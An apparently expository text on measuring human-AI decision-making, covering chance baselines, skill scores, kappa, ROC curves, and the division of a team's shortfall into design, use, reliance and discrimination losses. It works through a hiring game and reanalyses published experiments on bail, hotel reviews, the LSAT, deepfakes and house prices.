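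One proposal is to treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. Its framework, *computational reliabilism*, holds that a person may accept a result if the process behind it usually gives adequate results for that task. Evidence of reliability includes a record of the person and algorithm together doing better than either alone, tests on new groups of patients, sound training, and monitoring after each software update.

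On this view, complementarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability. No team can beat an algorithm that never makes a mistake, but a doctor who always follows it gives perfectly reliable diagnoses. The paper mentions that counting ties as complementarity could allow for such cases.

Most of these objections apply to the yes-or-no verdict, not to the comparison itself. An evaluator can report the difference in payoff from each reference point, separately for each group of patients, along with the hours people spent. The objection about timing applies to every score that depends on outcomes, and it doesn't prevent a hospital from using past cases to choose how to handle future ones.

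Counting a tie with the algorithm as a success would hide the difference between a reliable diagnosis and a doctor who improves it. A patient wants a reliable diagnosis, and a doctor who approves everything a perfect program recommends provides one. The hospital also has to decide whether those approvals are a good use of the doctor's time, and a tie means that the doctor has not improved accuracy.

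## The fair coin and other guesses made without information

A person who only matches a coin may have used no information at all, while one who only matches a reliable algorithm may still be deciding well. The random-choice benchmark, which McLaughlin and Spiess call "trivial", is easy to calculate, but beating it is weaker evidence of good decisions than it seems.

### What a coin scores

A coin toss has no connection to the unknown state θ. In a choice between actions 0 and 1, it therefore earns half of what each action would earn if someone took it every time:

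random-choice benchmark = ½ E[S(0, θ)] + ½ E[S(1, θ)]

If all mistakes are equally bad, a way of guessing can be scored by the share of cases it gets right. Always answering yes scores b, the *base rate*, which is the share of cases in which "yes" is right. Always answering no scores 1 − b. A fair coin gives each answer half the time, so on average it scores ½, whatever the base rate.

Choosing among k options with a fair k-sided die gives the right answer one time in k on average, whichever option is correct, because every option is equally likely to come up. If half of a test's questions have two options and half have four, random choice scores 37.5% on average.

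When some mistakes are worse than others, the base rate matters again. In the parking lot example, where p is the chance of frost, the coin averages −5 − 45p, halfway between the averages for never salting and always salting.

The coin's payoff is the average of the payoffs from the two constant actions, so the better constant action beats the coin unless both pay the same. It also does at least as well as any biased coin, whose payoff is a weighted average of the same two numbers. Someone who knows nothing about the individual case therefore can't do better than taking the same action every time.

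Researchers still use the coin because they can calculate its score before collecting any data, provided that all mistakes count equally, and because the score is the same for bail decisions as for medical scans. On a balanced test, where each answer is right equally often, 50% is also the expected score of anyone whose answers are unrelated to the truth. For example, a person who says yes nine times in ten without looking at the cases will average 50%.

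### What beating the coin does not show

In the hiring game, 18 of the 25 applicants are good, so a player who hires everyone without looking at any of them scores 72%. That score passes the usual 5% test for doing better than chance, because a fair coin gets 18 or more right only about 2.2% of the time. It is also the lowest score that passes, since the coin gets 17 or more right 5.4% of the time.

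The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that a fair coin made these decisions. But the player may still have known nothing about the applicants, because a fair coin is only one of many ways to decide without information.

More data does not make the fair coin a better test of skill. Players without an algorithm scored 69.5%, with a standard error that McLaughlin and Spiess put at 0.7 points. That is about 28 standard errors above the coin but 3.6 standard errors below hiring everyone, which takes no skill.

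Large samples can also make trivial differences statistically significant. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a score of 51% is two standard errors above the 50% expected from a coin, though few organisations would pay for the extra percentage point. Picking out the best individuals can make luck look like skill. If 120 people each tossed a coin for 25 applicants, two or three would probably get at least 18 right.

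### Stronger guesses

The coin has three common rivals. One is to give the commoner answer every time. Another is to guess at the base rate, which means saying yes at random as often as yes is right. The last is the rational agent who knows only the prior, and so takes the constant action with the highest expected payoff:

prior-only payoff = max over a of E[S(a, θ)]

Wu and colleagues call this the rational baseline. Guo and colleagues use the same name for a different baseline, which draws on the person's and the AI's predictions.

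The table compares the four. The formulas assume that all errors are equally bad, and b is now the share of cases in which the more common answer is right.

| Guess | Formula | Hiring game, 72% good | Parking lot, frost on 8% of nights | Parking lot, frost on 20% of nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | ½ | 50% | −8.58 | −14.00 |
| Guess at the base rate | b² + (1 − b)² | 59.7% | −8.06 | −17.60 |
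| Always the commoner answer | b | 72% | −7.96 | −20.00 |
| Rational agent who knows only the prior | b | 72% | −7.96 | −8.00 |

When both kinds of error count equally, the guesses always rank in the same order. Guessing at the base rate beats the coin by 2(b − ½)² and trails always giving the more common answer by (2b − 1)(1 − b), and neither amount can be negative. All four guesses score 50% when b is one half.

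The last column shows how unequal costs can change this order. If it freezes on one night in five, "no frost" is still the more common answer, but acting on it every night costs more than tossing a coin. The prior-only agent is the only one guaranteed to do at least as well as the other three.

### Correcting a score for chance

Several standard measures subtract some version of chance from a score. A *skill score* gives the improvement over a reference guess as a share of the largest improvement possible:

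skill score = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

The skill score is 0 for a tie with the reference and 1 for perfect performance, so its meaning depends on the reference. Players in the hiring game's control arm score 0.39 relative to the coin but −0.09 relative to hiring everyone.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters, has the same form. Here it measures agreement between the player's answers and the correct ones. Its reference is the agreement expected if the player gave each answer just as often but ignored the case. Control players hired 67% of applicants. If they had picked that 67% at random, they would have been right 0.67 × 0.72 + 0.33 × 0.28 = 57.5% of the time. Their kappa is therefore (69.5 − 57.5) / (100 − 57.5), or 0.28. Weather forecasters use the same calculation for yes-or-no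 forecasts and call it the Heidke skill score.

The *ROC curve* separates the two kinds of error. In the hiring game, its vertical axis would show the share of good applicants that a player hires, and its horizontal axis the share of bad ones. Someone who hires a fraction q of applicants blindly will on average hire a fraction q of each group, which puts them on the diagonal. The fair coin is in the middle of the diagonal, and hiring everyone is at its top right end. A point above the diagonal shows that the player's decisions are related to which applicants are good, whatever the base rate.

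The table applies these measures to the hiring game. The last four columns are calculated from the accuracies and hiring rates that McLaughlin and Spiess report, and from the number of good applicants in the pool (18).

| | Correct | Hired | Skill relative to coin | Skill relative to hiring everyone | Kappa | Height above diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring everyone | 72.0% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
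| Control | 69.5% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 30 points |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 75.3% | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 37 points |
| Triage | 78.8% | 65.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 54 points |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1% | 60.9% | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 63 points |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 66.9% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 60 points |

The control players hired about 75% of the good applicants and 46% of the bad ones. Their kappa is positive and they sit above the diagonal because they used some information about the applicants. Their skill score is negative because they still did worse than a policy of hiring everyone. An evaluator who reported only one of these figures would leave out one of these two results.

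Kappa has a drawback for comparing groups, because its reference depends on each group's hiring rate. Blind hiring would score 61.1% at the Predictive players' rate but only 54.8% at the Complementary Triage players' rate, although both groups faced the same 25 applicants. The drawback of height above the diagonal is that it gives the seven bad applicants as much total weight as the 18 good ones, which is why Complementary Triage comes out slightly ahead of Complementary on this measure. Neither drawback matters much for judging whether people used any information, but an employer who wants to know which rule pays best should compare payoffs.

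### Choosing the floor

The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. The coin is enough when the test is balanced and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, since every guess made without information then scores 50%. Experimenters who choose their own cases can set up such a test. The coin is also a reasonable reference for someone who doesn't know which answer is more common. Always giving the same answer in the hiring game would score 72% or 28%, depending on the answer chosen, whereas the coin averages 50%.

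The better constant action is the right minimum standard for an organisation that could adopt a blanket policy, such as releasing every defendant or scanning every patient. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the better policy is to always give the answer that is correct more often. Otherwise the organisation has to compare the expected payoffs of the two actions, as the prior-only agent does.

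The prior-only agent is also the right reference for measuring the value of a signal, as in Wu and colleagues' work on charts. But this agent knows the base rate, and participants may not. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, an experimenter who withheld the base rate can't treat a score below the agent's as proof of faulty reasoning.

Guessing at the base rate is rarely a sensible policy, but it is the right minimum standard for a selection committee with a fixed number of places. If the employer had to hire exactly 18 of the 25 applicants, it could not hire everyone. Choosing 18 at random would give the right decision for an average of 14.9 applicants, or 59.7%, the same as guessing at the base rate.

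### Scores below chance

In any case with two actions, the payoff of the chosen action and the payoff of the other one add up to S(0, θ) + S(1, θ). The coin earns half of that sum on average, which gives a simple rule for someone who reverses every decision:

payoff after reversing = 2 × random-choice benchmark − original payoff

A person who scores 30% on a balanced test would score 70% by doing the opposite each time. If 30% is too low to be bad luck, the decisions contain information that the person is using backwards. With 25 decisions, bad luck can often explain a score below 50%, since a fair coin scores 40% or less about 21% of the time.

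On an unbalanced test, a low score may come from decisions that use no information about the cases. Someone who rejects every applicant in the hiring game scores 28%, and reversing those decisions would just mean hiring everyone. A point below the ROC diagonal, or a negative kappa, is better evidence that the decisions are negatively correlated with the correct answers.

Such a result can have several causes:

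- **Systematic error.** A manager may prefer confident interviewees for a job in which they tend to do badly.
- **A misleading adviser.** Suppose an algorithm is right in only 30% of cases on a balanced test. People who follow it 80% of the time and otherwise guess will score 34%.
- **Inverted labels.** If one file uses 1 for "good" and another uses it for "bad", people who are right 80% of the time will appear to score 20%.

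The labels are the easiest to check, because the evaluator can go through a few cases by hand. If they are correct, the evaluator can compare people's scores with and without the advice. If the score recovers without the advice, the adviser is probably the cause.

A low score in a group of cases selected by outcome is not evidence of any of these problems. A player who sees only the role does best by hiring all ten Sales applicants, four of whom are bad. That policy scores 0% on the four bad applicants, far below chance, but the player could not have known from the screen which four they were.

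### Random advice is different from random decisions

A coin can also determine the advice rather than the decision. If the algorithm in the hiring game sent "hire" or "don't hire" at random, a player who followed it would average 50%. A rational player would ignore it and score 76% by using the role alone.

Messages that carry no information can raise people's scores. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In Lai and Tan's ranking, people who saw the AI's answer with a randomly generated heatmap accepted it more often, and did better, than people who saw the answer alone. The AI was much better at the task than the people, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would have helped. An experimenter who left out the random heatmap might have credited the real heatmap with the whole improvement.

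In other cases, only the timing of good advice is random. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

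One group got no advice. In the other four, people first made their own estimate and could revise it if they then saw the algorithm's:

- *Update* showed the algorithm's estimate every time.
- *Random* showed it with a probability of 30%, except when it matched the person's own.
- *Learned* used a model trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth, and advised only then.
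- *Omniscient* looked up what the defendant had really done, and advised only when the algorithm was in fact closer.

The quadratic score, which also set participants' bonuses, is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the error. The table also includes several guesses made without information, calculated from the 32.6% of defendants in the sample who missed court or were arrested.

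| | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the eleven answers at random | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| Always answer 0% | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| People with no advice | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Always answer 50% | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| People with *Random* | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| People with *Update* | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Always answer 30% | 0.780 | 0.570 |
| People with *Learned* | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |
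| People with *Omniscient* | 0.825 | 0.653 |

Showing people the algorithm's estimate at random, in only a quarter of cases, raised the quadratic score by 0.036, about 70% of the gain from constant advice. The estimates were equally informative, but people copied 68% of those that differed from their own, compared with 31% under *Update*. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. Within the *Random* group, people who saw less advice tended to follow it more, which supports this explanation.

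*Learned* did better than *Random*, but the two differed in more than the timing of advice. *Learned* gave advice more often, in 37% of cases. It also displayed a warning that the person's estimate was likely to have a high error, whereas *Random* displayed only the algorithm's prediction. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better timing.

Noti and Chen treat *Omniscient* as an upper bound on what better timing could achieve. Like the case-by-case oracle, it has the flaw of depending on the outcome, and it even reveals the outcome to anyone who knows the rule. If a person says 20% and the algorithm says 40%, the algorithm is closer only if the defendant did miss court or get arrested. A participant who knew the rule could have answered 100% whenever the advice was higher than their own estimate and 0% whenever it was lower, and been exactly right each time.

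The other results look better or worse depending on which guess in the table they are compared with. People without advice easily beat a random pick but did worse than a fixed answer of 50%. Even *Learned* only equalled a fixed answer of 30%. On the linear score, always answering 0% beats every group and the algorithm, because that score rewards extreme answers when one outcome is more common. The "coin" can also be defined in more than one way for estimates like these. A coin that picks between 0% and 100% has a quadratic score of 0.50, while a random pick from all eleven answers gets 0.65.

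Participants who only tied with a fixed answer could still tell riskier defendants from safer ones to some extent, but they lost much of the benefit by giving poorly calibrated percentages. Noti and Chen also counted every estimate above 30% as a prediction of high risk. By that measure, people without advice flagged 64% of the defendants who went on to miss court or be arrested and 53% of the others, which puts them 11 points above the ROC diagonal. With *Learned*, the figures were 49% and 23%, or 26 points above it. A fixed answer of 30% flags nobody, so it stays on the diagonal.

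## Measuring how much of the possible gain was realised

A score is easier to interpret when it is placed between a floor and a ceiling. The *share realised* is the part of that range that people covered:

share realised = (observed score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This measure is the skill score with another ceiling in place of the perfect score. If that ceiling is the feasible optimum, people aren't penalised for mistakes that nobody with their information could have avoided.

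### One experiment, three floors

In the hiring game the ceiling is 96%. The table gives the share realised from three floors.

| | Observed | From the coin (50%) | From people alone (69.5%) | From the best algorithm alone (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 69.5% | 42% | 0% | −33% |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 57% | 25% | 1% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 63% | 35% | 14% |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1% | 65% | 40% | 21% |
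| Complementary | 81.6% | 69% | 46% | 28% |

An employer could truthfully report that players with Complementary realised 69%, 46% or 28% of the possible gain, depending on the baseline. The 69% measures their improvement over guessing, so it includes the benefit of knowing that Engineers are good. The 46% measures their improvement over unaided people, but part of the possible improvement needed no algorithm, since using the role consistently would have taken unaided people from 69.5% to 76%. The 28% measures what the players added to automation, as a share of the most they could have added.

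Guo and colleagues use the better of the human alone and the AI alone as the floor. They call the distance from this floor to their rational benchmark the *value of rational complementation*, and suggest expressing the difference between two conditions as a share of it. In the hiring game the distance is 20 points, so the 5.4-point difference between Complementary and Predictive is 27% of what collaboration could have added.

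### When the floor changes the ranking

Within one task, the choice of floor doesn't change the order of the arms, because the formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same range. It also doesn't change the ratio between their missed shares. Players with Complementary fell 14.4 points short of the feasible optimum and players with Predictive fell 19.8 points short, so the first group's missed share is 73% of the second's whatever the floor.

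This holds only if every arm has the same ceiling. If an evaluator measures each group on a range from the coin to its own rule's ceiling, the results are 77% for Predictive, 75% for Complementary, 69% for Triage and 65% for Complementary Triage. Predictive has the lowest score but the highest percentage, because its low ceiling makes the range short.

Comparisons between tasks are even less safe. Suppose one team checks X-rays for fractures, another checks invoices for fraud, and a coin flip would be right half the time in both tasks.

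| | X-rays | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm alone | 60% | 84% |
| Team | 75% | 86% |
| Feasible optimum | 90% | 94% |
| Share realised from the coin | 63% | 82% |
| Share realised from the best algorithm | 50% | 20% |

The invoice team looks better when measured against the coin and worse when measured against the algorithm, because its algorithm alone would have achieved most of the team's improvement over the coin. Someone deciding where human checkers are worth their salaries should use the last row, along with the gains in points (15 for the X-rays and 2 for the invoices).

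The ratio also becomes unstable when the floor and the ceiling are close together. If both are known exactly, its standard error is the standard error of the observed score divided by the range between them. McLaughlin and Spiess put the standard error for Complementary at 0.7 points, which becomes 1.5 points of share realised when the coin is the floor and 3.5 when the algorithm is. If the floor were 87% and the ceiling 88%, the same error would become 70 points. A team scoring 86% would have realised −100% of the range, and a team scoring 85% would have realised −200%. If the ceiling were really 87.5%, those figures would double. When the range is that narrow, an evaluator would do better to report the scores and say that there was little to gain.

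### Losses from the rule and losses from its use

A team can fall short of the feasible optimum because its recommendation rule leaves out something useful, or because people make poor use of what they have. The two parts add up to the whole shortfall:

design loss = feasible optimum − rule ceiling

use loss = rule ceiling − observed score

For people without an algorithm, the ceiling is the 76% that a rational agent scores from the role alone.

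| | Design loss | Use loss | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20.0 | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| Predictive | 12.0 | 7.8 | 19.8 |
| Triage | 4.0 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| Complementary Triage | 0.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Complementary | 4.0 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

People with no algorithm had the smallest use loss because they had the least information to misuse, so a small use loss does not show that a system is good. With Complementary Triage, the entire shortfall is use loss, so a designer who looked only at the messages would find nothing to fix.

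The two columns are not independent, because a change that reduces design loss can increase use loss. Switching from Complementary to Complementary Triage reduces design loss by 4 points but increases use loss by 5.5 points, so the score falls. The use loss of a new rule is unknown until people have tried it.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI help in a similar way. The *marginal value* of the AI's information is how much it raises a rational agent's score above what the agent could achieve with only the human's information. The *behavioural penalty* is how much people lose by using the AI's signal imperfectly. AI help makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. For Predictive, the marginal value is 8 points (from 76% to 84%) and the penalty is the use loss of 7.8 points, so the gain is 0.2 points.

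The model of Amin and colleagues assumes that people use their own information perfectly before they receive advice, but real players were already losing 6.5 points at that stage. Their gain over deciding alone is so the rise in the ceiling minus the rise in use loss. That is 8 − 1.3 = 6.7 points for Predictive, 16 − 3.9 = 12.1 for Complementary and 20 − 9.4 = 10.6 for Complementary Triage. Complementary Triage offers the most information, but players wasted almost half of what it added.

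### Following the messages to the letter

McLaughlin and Spiess divide the score differently. Their *triage effect* is the score that would result if people followed every message and decided like the control group when they received no message. The *response effect* is the difference between that score and the actual one. The figures for the two triage rules below are calculated from the control group's results for each personality type.

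| | Triage effect | Response effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 76.0% | +0.2 | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 72.0% | +9.6 | 81.6% |
| Triage | 74.6% | +4.2 | 78.8% |
| Complementary Triage | 70.6% | +9.5 | 80.1% |

Given enough data on outcomes and unaided decisions, a designer can calculate the triage effect before anyone has used the rule. Measuring the response effect requires an experiment. In this experiment, a designer who chose the rule with the best triage effect would have picked Predictive, which gave the worst results of the four.

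A large response effect is not an achievement in itself, because bad messages can also produce one. For example, if a rule sent the opposite of every Predictive message, following its messages would score 24%. Players who ignored them and decided like the control group would have a response effect of +45.5 points without learning anything from the algorithm.

The response effect can also be near zero when players often depart from the message, because good and bad departures offset each other. Players with Predictive departed from the message in 19.7% of cases. With only two actions, departing from a wrong message always gives the right decision and departing from a right one always gives a mistake, so the net effect and the total number of departures determine how many there were of each kind. The next table shows this split for the two rules that always send a message and adds the rational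 agent, who is assumed to follow the message when both actions are equally good.

| Per 25 applicants | Wrong messages corrected | Right messages overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Players with Predictive | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Rational agent with Predictive | 2 | 0 |
| Players with Complementary | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Rational agent with Complementary | 6 | 1 |

Players with Predictive scored the same as they would have by always following the messages, although they often overruled them. They corrected about as many wrong messages as a rational agent would, but lost the benefit by overruling nearly as many right ones.

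Players with Complementary departed from 25.6% of the messages, close to the rational agent's 28%. A rational agent limited to 25.6% would accept the "hire" message for a few more Communications applicants and lose 0.8 points. The rest of the players' 10.4-point use loss comes from following and overruling the wrong messages. But this calculation treats the players as one group. Some may have followed the messages too often and others too rarely, in which case the wrong frequency would account for more than 0.8 points of the loss.

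### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues turn this distinction into a general method. The usual definition of appropriate reliance on an AI, accepting its answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, can lead to contradictory advice. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people accept 85 of its right answers and 9 of its wrong ones. Nine of their 14 mistakes come from accepting wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance, but they would have made only 10 mistakes if they had accepted every answer.

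Guo and colleagues define the appropriate *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which their rational agent sides with the AI. Deviating from that level may reduce the payoff a lot or hardly at all, so they measure the loss in payoff.

To do this they add another agent, who is rational in every way but has to keep to the reliance level that people actually showed. This agent ranks the cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's, and accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list down until reaching the required number. Write R for the score of the unrestricted rational agent, Rᵐ for the score of the restricted one, B for people's actual score and Δ for the value of rational complementation. The two losses are

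reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

*Reliance loss* comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. The two losses and the share of the possible gain that was realised add up to 1.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. In 60 of these cases the scan is clear, and the AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 40 the scan is blurred, and the AI is right 30% of the time. The doctor sides with the AI on 56 of the clear scans and 19 of the blurred ones.

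| | Sides with the AI | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's answer | 100 | 60 |
| Rational agent | 60 | 76 |
| Rational agent who must accept 75 answers | 75 | 70 |
| Doctor | 75 | 66 |

The rational agent accepts the AI's answer on all the clear scans and none of the blurred ones. The restricted agent must also accept 15 answers about blurred scans. Of the 16 correct decisions that collaboration could have added, the doctor gained 6, lost 6 by relying on the AI too often, and lost 4 by choosing the wrong cases. The reliance loss is therefore 37.5% and the discrimination loss 25%.

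### Three published experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier studies, and it changed the reading of each.

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people did better and accepted the AI's answers more often as they saw more information from it. But in every condition they scored below the AI alone, and so did the restricted rational agent. People rejected the AI's answers so often that, even if they had chosen perfectly which ones to reject, they would have scored lower than by accepting them all. The unrestricted rational agent barely beat the AI, so almost no complementarity was possible. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying it.

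The method also separated two conditions with similar reliance loss. People who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was likely to be more accurate than they were. That explanation is incomplete, because the figure was the same for every review and could not show which ones the AI got wrong. It may have helped people compare the AI with their own confidence in each case, or made their decisions less erratic.

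The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used an AI about as accurate as its users. People answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation. Every group that had the AI's help did better than both the people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not detectably improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

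People relied on the AI more than the rational agent would have, but Guo and colleagues found that this accounted for only a small part of the loss. The restricted agent scored almost as much as the unrestricted one, while people achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They mainly had trouble choosing which of the AI's answers to accept, so warning them to trust it less would have helped little. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show when the AI tends to be right, rather than ones that only describe how it reached its answer.

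The measured discrimination loss depends on the estimate of the rational agent's score. The main analysis deliberately overestimates this score by letting the agent learn from the outcomes it is predicting, so the overestimate may account for some of the measured loss. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss in the LSAT data.

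In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, both as a probability and as a yes or no. Some people saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others made their own prediction first. The two groups were about equally accurate. In the reanalysis, however, the floor was slightly higher for those who saw the AI's prediction at once, so equal scores meant they had done slightly worse relative to what was possible. Guo and colleagues also report that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The reliance finding is less certain, because Guo and colleagues describe the opposite difference in the appendix with the more cautious estimate.

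They also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers, because the probabilities scored higher on the same scale. Much of that difference could come from the scoring rule, which is 1 minus the squared error. A person who correctly puts the chance of rearrest at 60% can expect to score 0.76 by reporting that probability but only 0.60 by answering yes. The comparison with people's own predictions is better evidence. The assisted probabilities scored higher than people's own, while the assisted yes-or-no answers scored about the same.

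### What the splits leave unexplained

Splitting the loss shows where payoff was lost but not why. Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge how likely the AI is to be right or because they misjudge themselves. People who misjudge the AI need to learn about it, while those who misjudge themselves need to learn about their own record. Guo and colleagues also expect that a remedy for one kind of loss will usually affect the other.

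Inconsistency produces discrimination loss as well. If the doctor in the example had accepted the AI's answer for 60 patients chosen at random, the reliance level would have been perfect, so the reliance loss would have been zero. The expected score would have been 52, and an evaluator could not have told from these numbers whether the doctor held wrong beliefs about the scans or had stopped looking at them. A person who always accepts the AI's answer has no discrimination loss, even if they cannot tell a clear scan from a blurred one, because there are no choices left to get wrong.

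The method also requires people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Players in the hiring game never did this when they had an algorithm, so their reliance level in this sense is unknown. The earlier calculation therefore had to count departures from the messages.

An average loss doesn't show how the loss is spread across players. The use loss of 10.4 points with Complementary could mean that every player was a little careless, or that a quarter of them tossed coins and the rest played perfectly, which would lose 0.25 × (92 − 50) = 10.5 points. Individual scores across the whole experiment had a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with roughly 8 from luck alone over 25 decisions, so the players clearly did differ. McLaughlin and Spiess found noisier decisions among players who had misunderstood their rule, especially about Sales applicants under the two complementary rules.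 They interpret the overall pattern as noisy decisions plus a penalty for complicated rules. This fits the data, but the experiment didn't vary complexity separately from the content of the messages.

A related measure can at least show which information people left unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value a signal adds to someone's decisions as how much better a rational agent does when it sees both the signal and the decisions than when it sees the decisions alone. In the hiring game's control arm, a rational agent who saw only the players' decisions would hire everyone, because slightly more than half of the applicants they rejected were good. This agent would score 72%. If it also saw the role, it would score 76%, so the role added 4 points to the players' decisions even though it had been on their screens.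 If it instead saw the personality type, which the players never saw, it would score about 78%.

The 4 points show that players wasted information they had, but the cause could be boredom, a habit of probability matching, or a belief that hiring everyone in Sales was too simple to be right. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to vary one of them for randomly chosen players. For instance, the experimenter could show those players the chance that an applicant with a given role and message is good. If their use loss disappeared, the difficulty was working out that chance. If it stayed, they were failing to act on a number they already had.

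## Estimating the reference points from real data

Outside an invented task like the hiring game, an evaluator has to estimate the joint distribution from a limited number of past cases. Hospital and court records also omit whatever the doctor or judge noticed but did not write down. Some outcomes are missing too. For example, when a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

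### Why an estimated ceiling comes out too high

One way to estimate a ceiling on accuracy is to group past cases by their signals, find the action that did best in each group, and count how often that action was right. This estimate is too high on average because it uses the same outcomes to choose each action and to score it.

Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, so that the true ceiling is 50%, and each pattern of signals appears in four cases. The four outcomes will split 4–0 in one eighth of the patterns, 3–1 in half of them and 2–2 in the other three eighths. The better action then looks right in 100%, 75% or 50% of the cases, which gives an apparent ceiling of

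1/8 × 100% + 1/2 × 75% + 3/8 × 50% = 68.75%

With only one case per pattern, the apparent ceiling would be 100%. Collecting more patterns does not remove this bias. The usual 95% confidence interval accounts for noise but not for bias, so with 1,000 patterns of four cases each, it would run from about 67.7% to 69.8% even though the true ceiling is 50%.

The standard remedy is to choose the actions on one set of cases and score them on another, called *held-out data*. For the coin tosses, this gives the correct 50% on average. When the signals carry information, however, the held-out score tends to be too low, because a rule learned from few cases sometimes picks the wrong action. The table compares the two methods for coin tosses and for patterns in which the better action is right 60% of the time.

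| Cases per pattern | True ceiling 50%: same data | True ceiling 50%: held-out data | True ceiling 60%: same data | True ceiling 60%: held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.8% | 50% | 70.2% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 56.3% | 50% | 60.7% | 58.0% |

On average, the first estimate is at least as high as the true ceiling and the second is no higher than it, so reporting both gives a useful range. With four cases per pattern, however, the range is too wide to help much.

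Coarser signals put more cases in each group, which narrows the range, but they can also lower the ceiling. When the factory's records combined two sensor readings as "medium", the best rule's score fell from 77.5% to 72.5%. After such a merger, even the same-data estimate may be below the ceiling for the original signals.

With scans or free text, no two cases are alike, so they can't be grouped. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* instead trains a model to predict the state from the signals and treats its prediction as the rational agent's posterior belief. The researchers warn that the model needs cross-validation, in which each part of the data is held out in turn. The model's probabilities also need checking against how often the predicted events happen. The researchers repeated their estimates with linear regression, gradient boosting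 and neural networks, since a ceiling that changes a lot with the type of model is not well established.

Human scores need the same care when an evaluator uses them to single out individuals. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, compared an algorithm with Chinese doctors who had judged which couples were at risk of an abnormal birth. The median doctor had only about 400 diagnoses in the data, so some doctors would look bad by chance. The researchers used one part of the data to choose which doctors the algorithm should replace, about 46% of them, and another part to measure the effect. On the second part, the mixture of algorithm and remaining doctors raised the true positive rate by 46.6% and lowered the false positive rate by 10.1%.

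### Decisions as traces of what people knew

A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey, which the file doesn't record. A ceiling calculated from the file alone would be too low, and good doctors could beat it.

The measure from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* that showed what the role could add to the hiring players' decisions can also show what a doctor's decisions add to a file. If people use a piece of information, their decisions must vary with it. So if a rational agent scores higher on held-out cases with the file and the doctor's decision than with the file alone, the decisions contain information that the file lacks.

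The researchers applied this to a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or *deepfakes*, meaning videos faked with AI. The recorded signals were the people's answers, an AI's predictions, and seven features such as whether a face flickered. A rational agent who knew only the prior would score 0%, and one who saw all the recorded signals would score 100%. On this scale, the AI's predictions alone were worth about 65% and people's unaided answers about 15%.

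The answers people gave after seeing the AI's prediction were worth only about 30%. A rational agent would get less than half as much from those answers as from the AI's prediction itself, so people lost much of the AI's information when they combined it with their own.

These figures measure information, not accuracy. Someone who gave the wrong answer every time would score 100%, since a rational agent would reverse every answer. The figures are also shares of the information in the recorded signals, and seven features leave out most of what is in a video.

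The method detects only the private information that people act on. If a doctor sees a warning sign and ignores it, that sign does not affect the decision, and a yes-or-no decision does not show how sure the doctor was. Adding the decisions therefore raises the estimated ceiling towards the true one, but the estimate may still be too low.

The researchers also tested whether their measure predicts which AI will help people more. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first used two features that the experimenters had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. By the researchers' measure, the first AI therefore had more to add to people's estimates. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI.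 The difference is in the predicted direction but small, given that the experimenters had deliberately let the first AI use information that participants couldn't.

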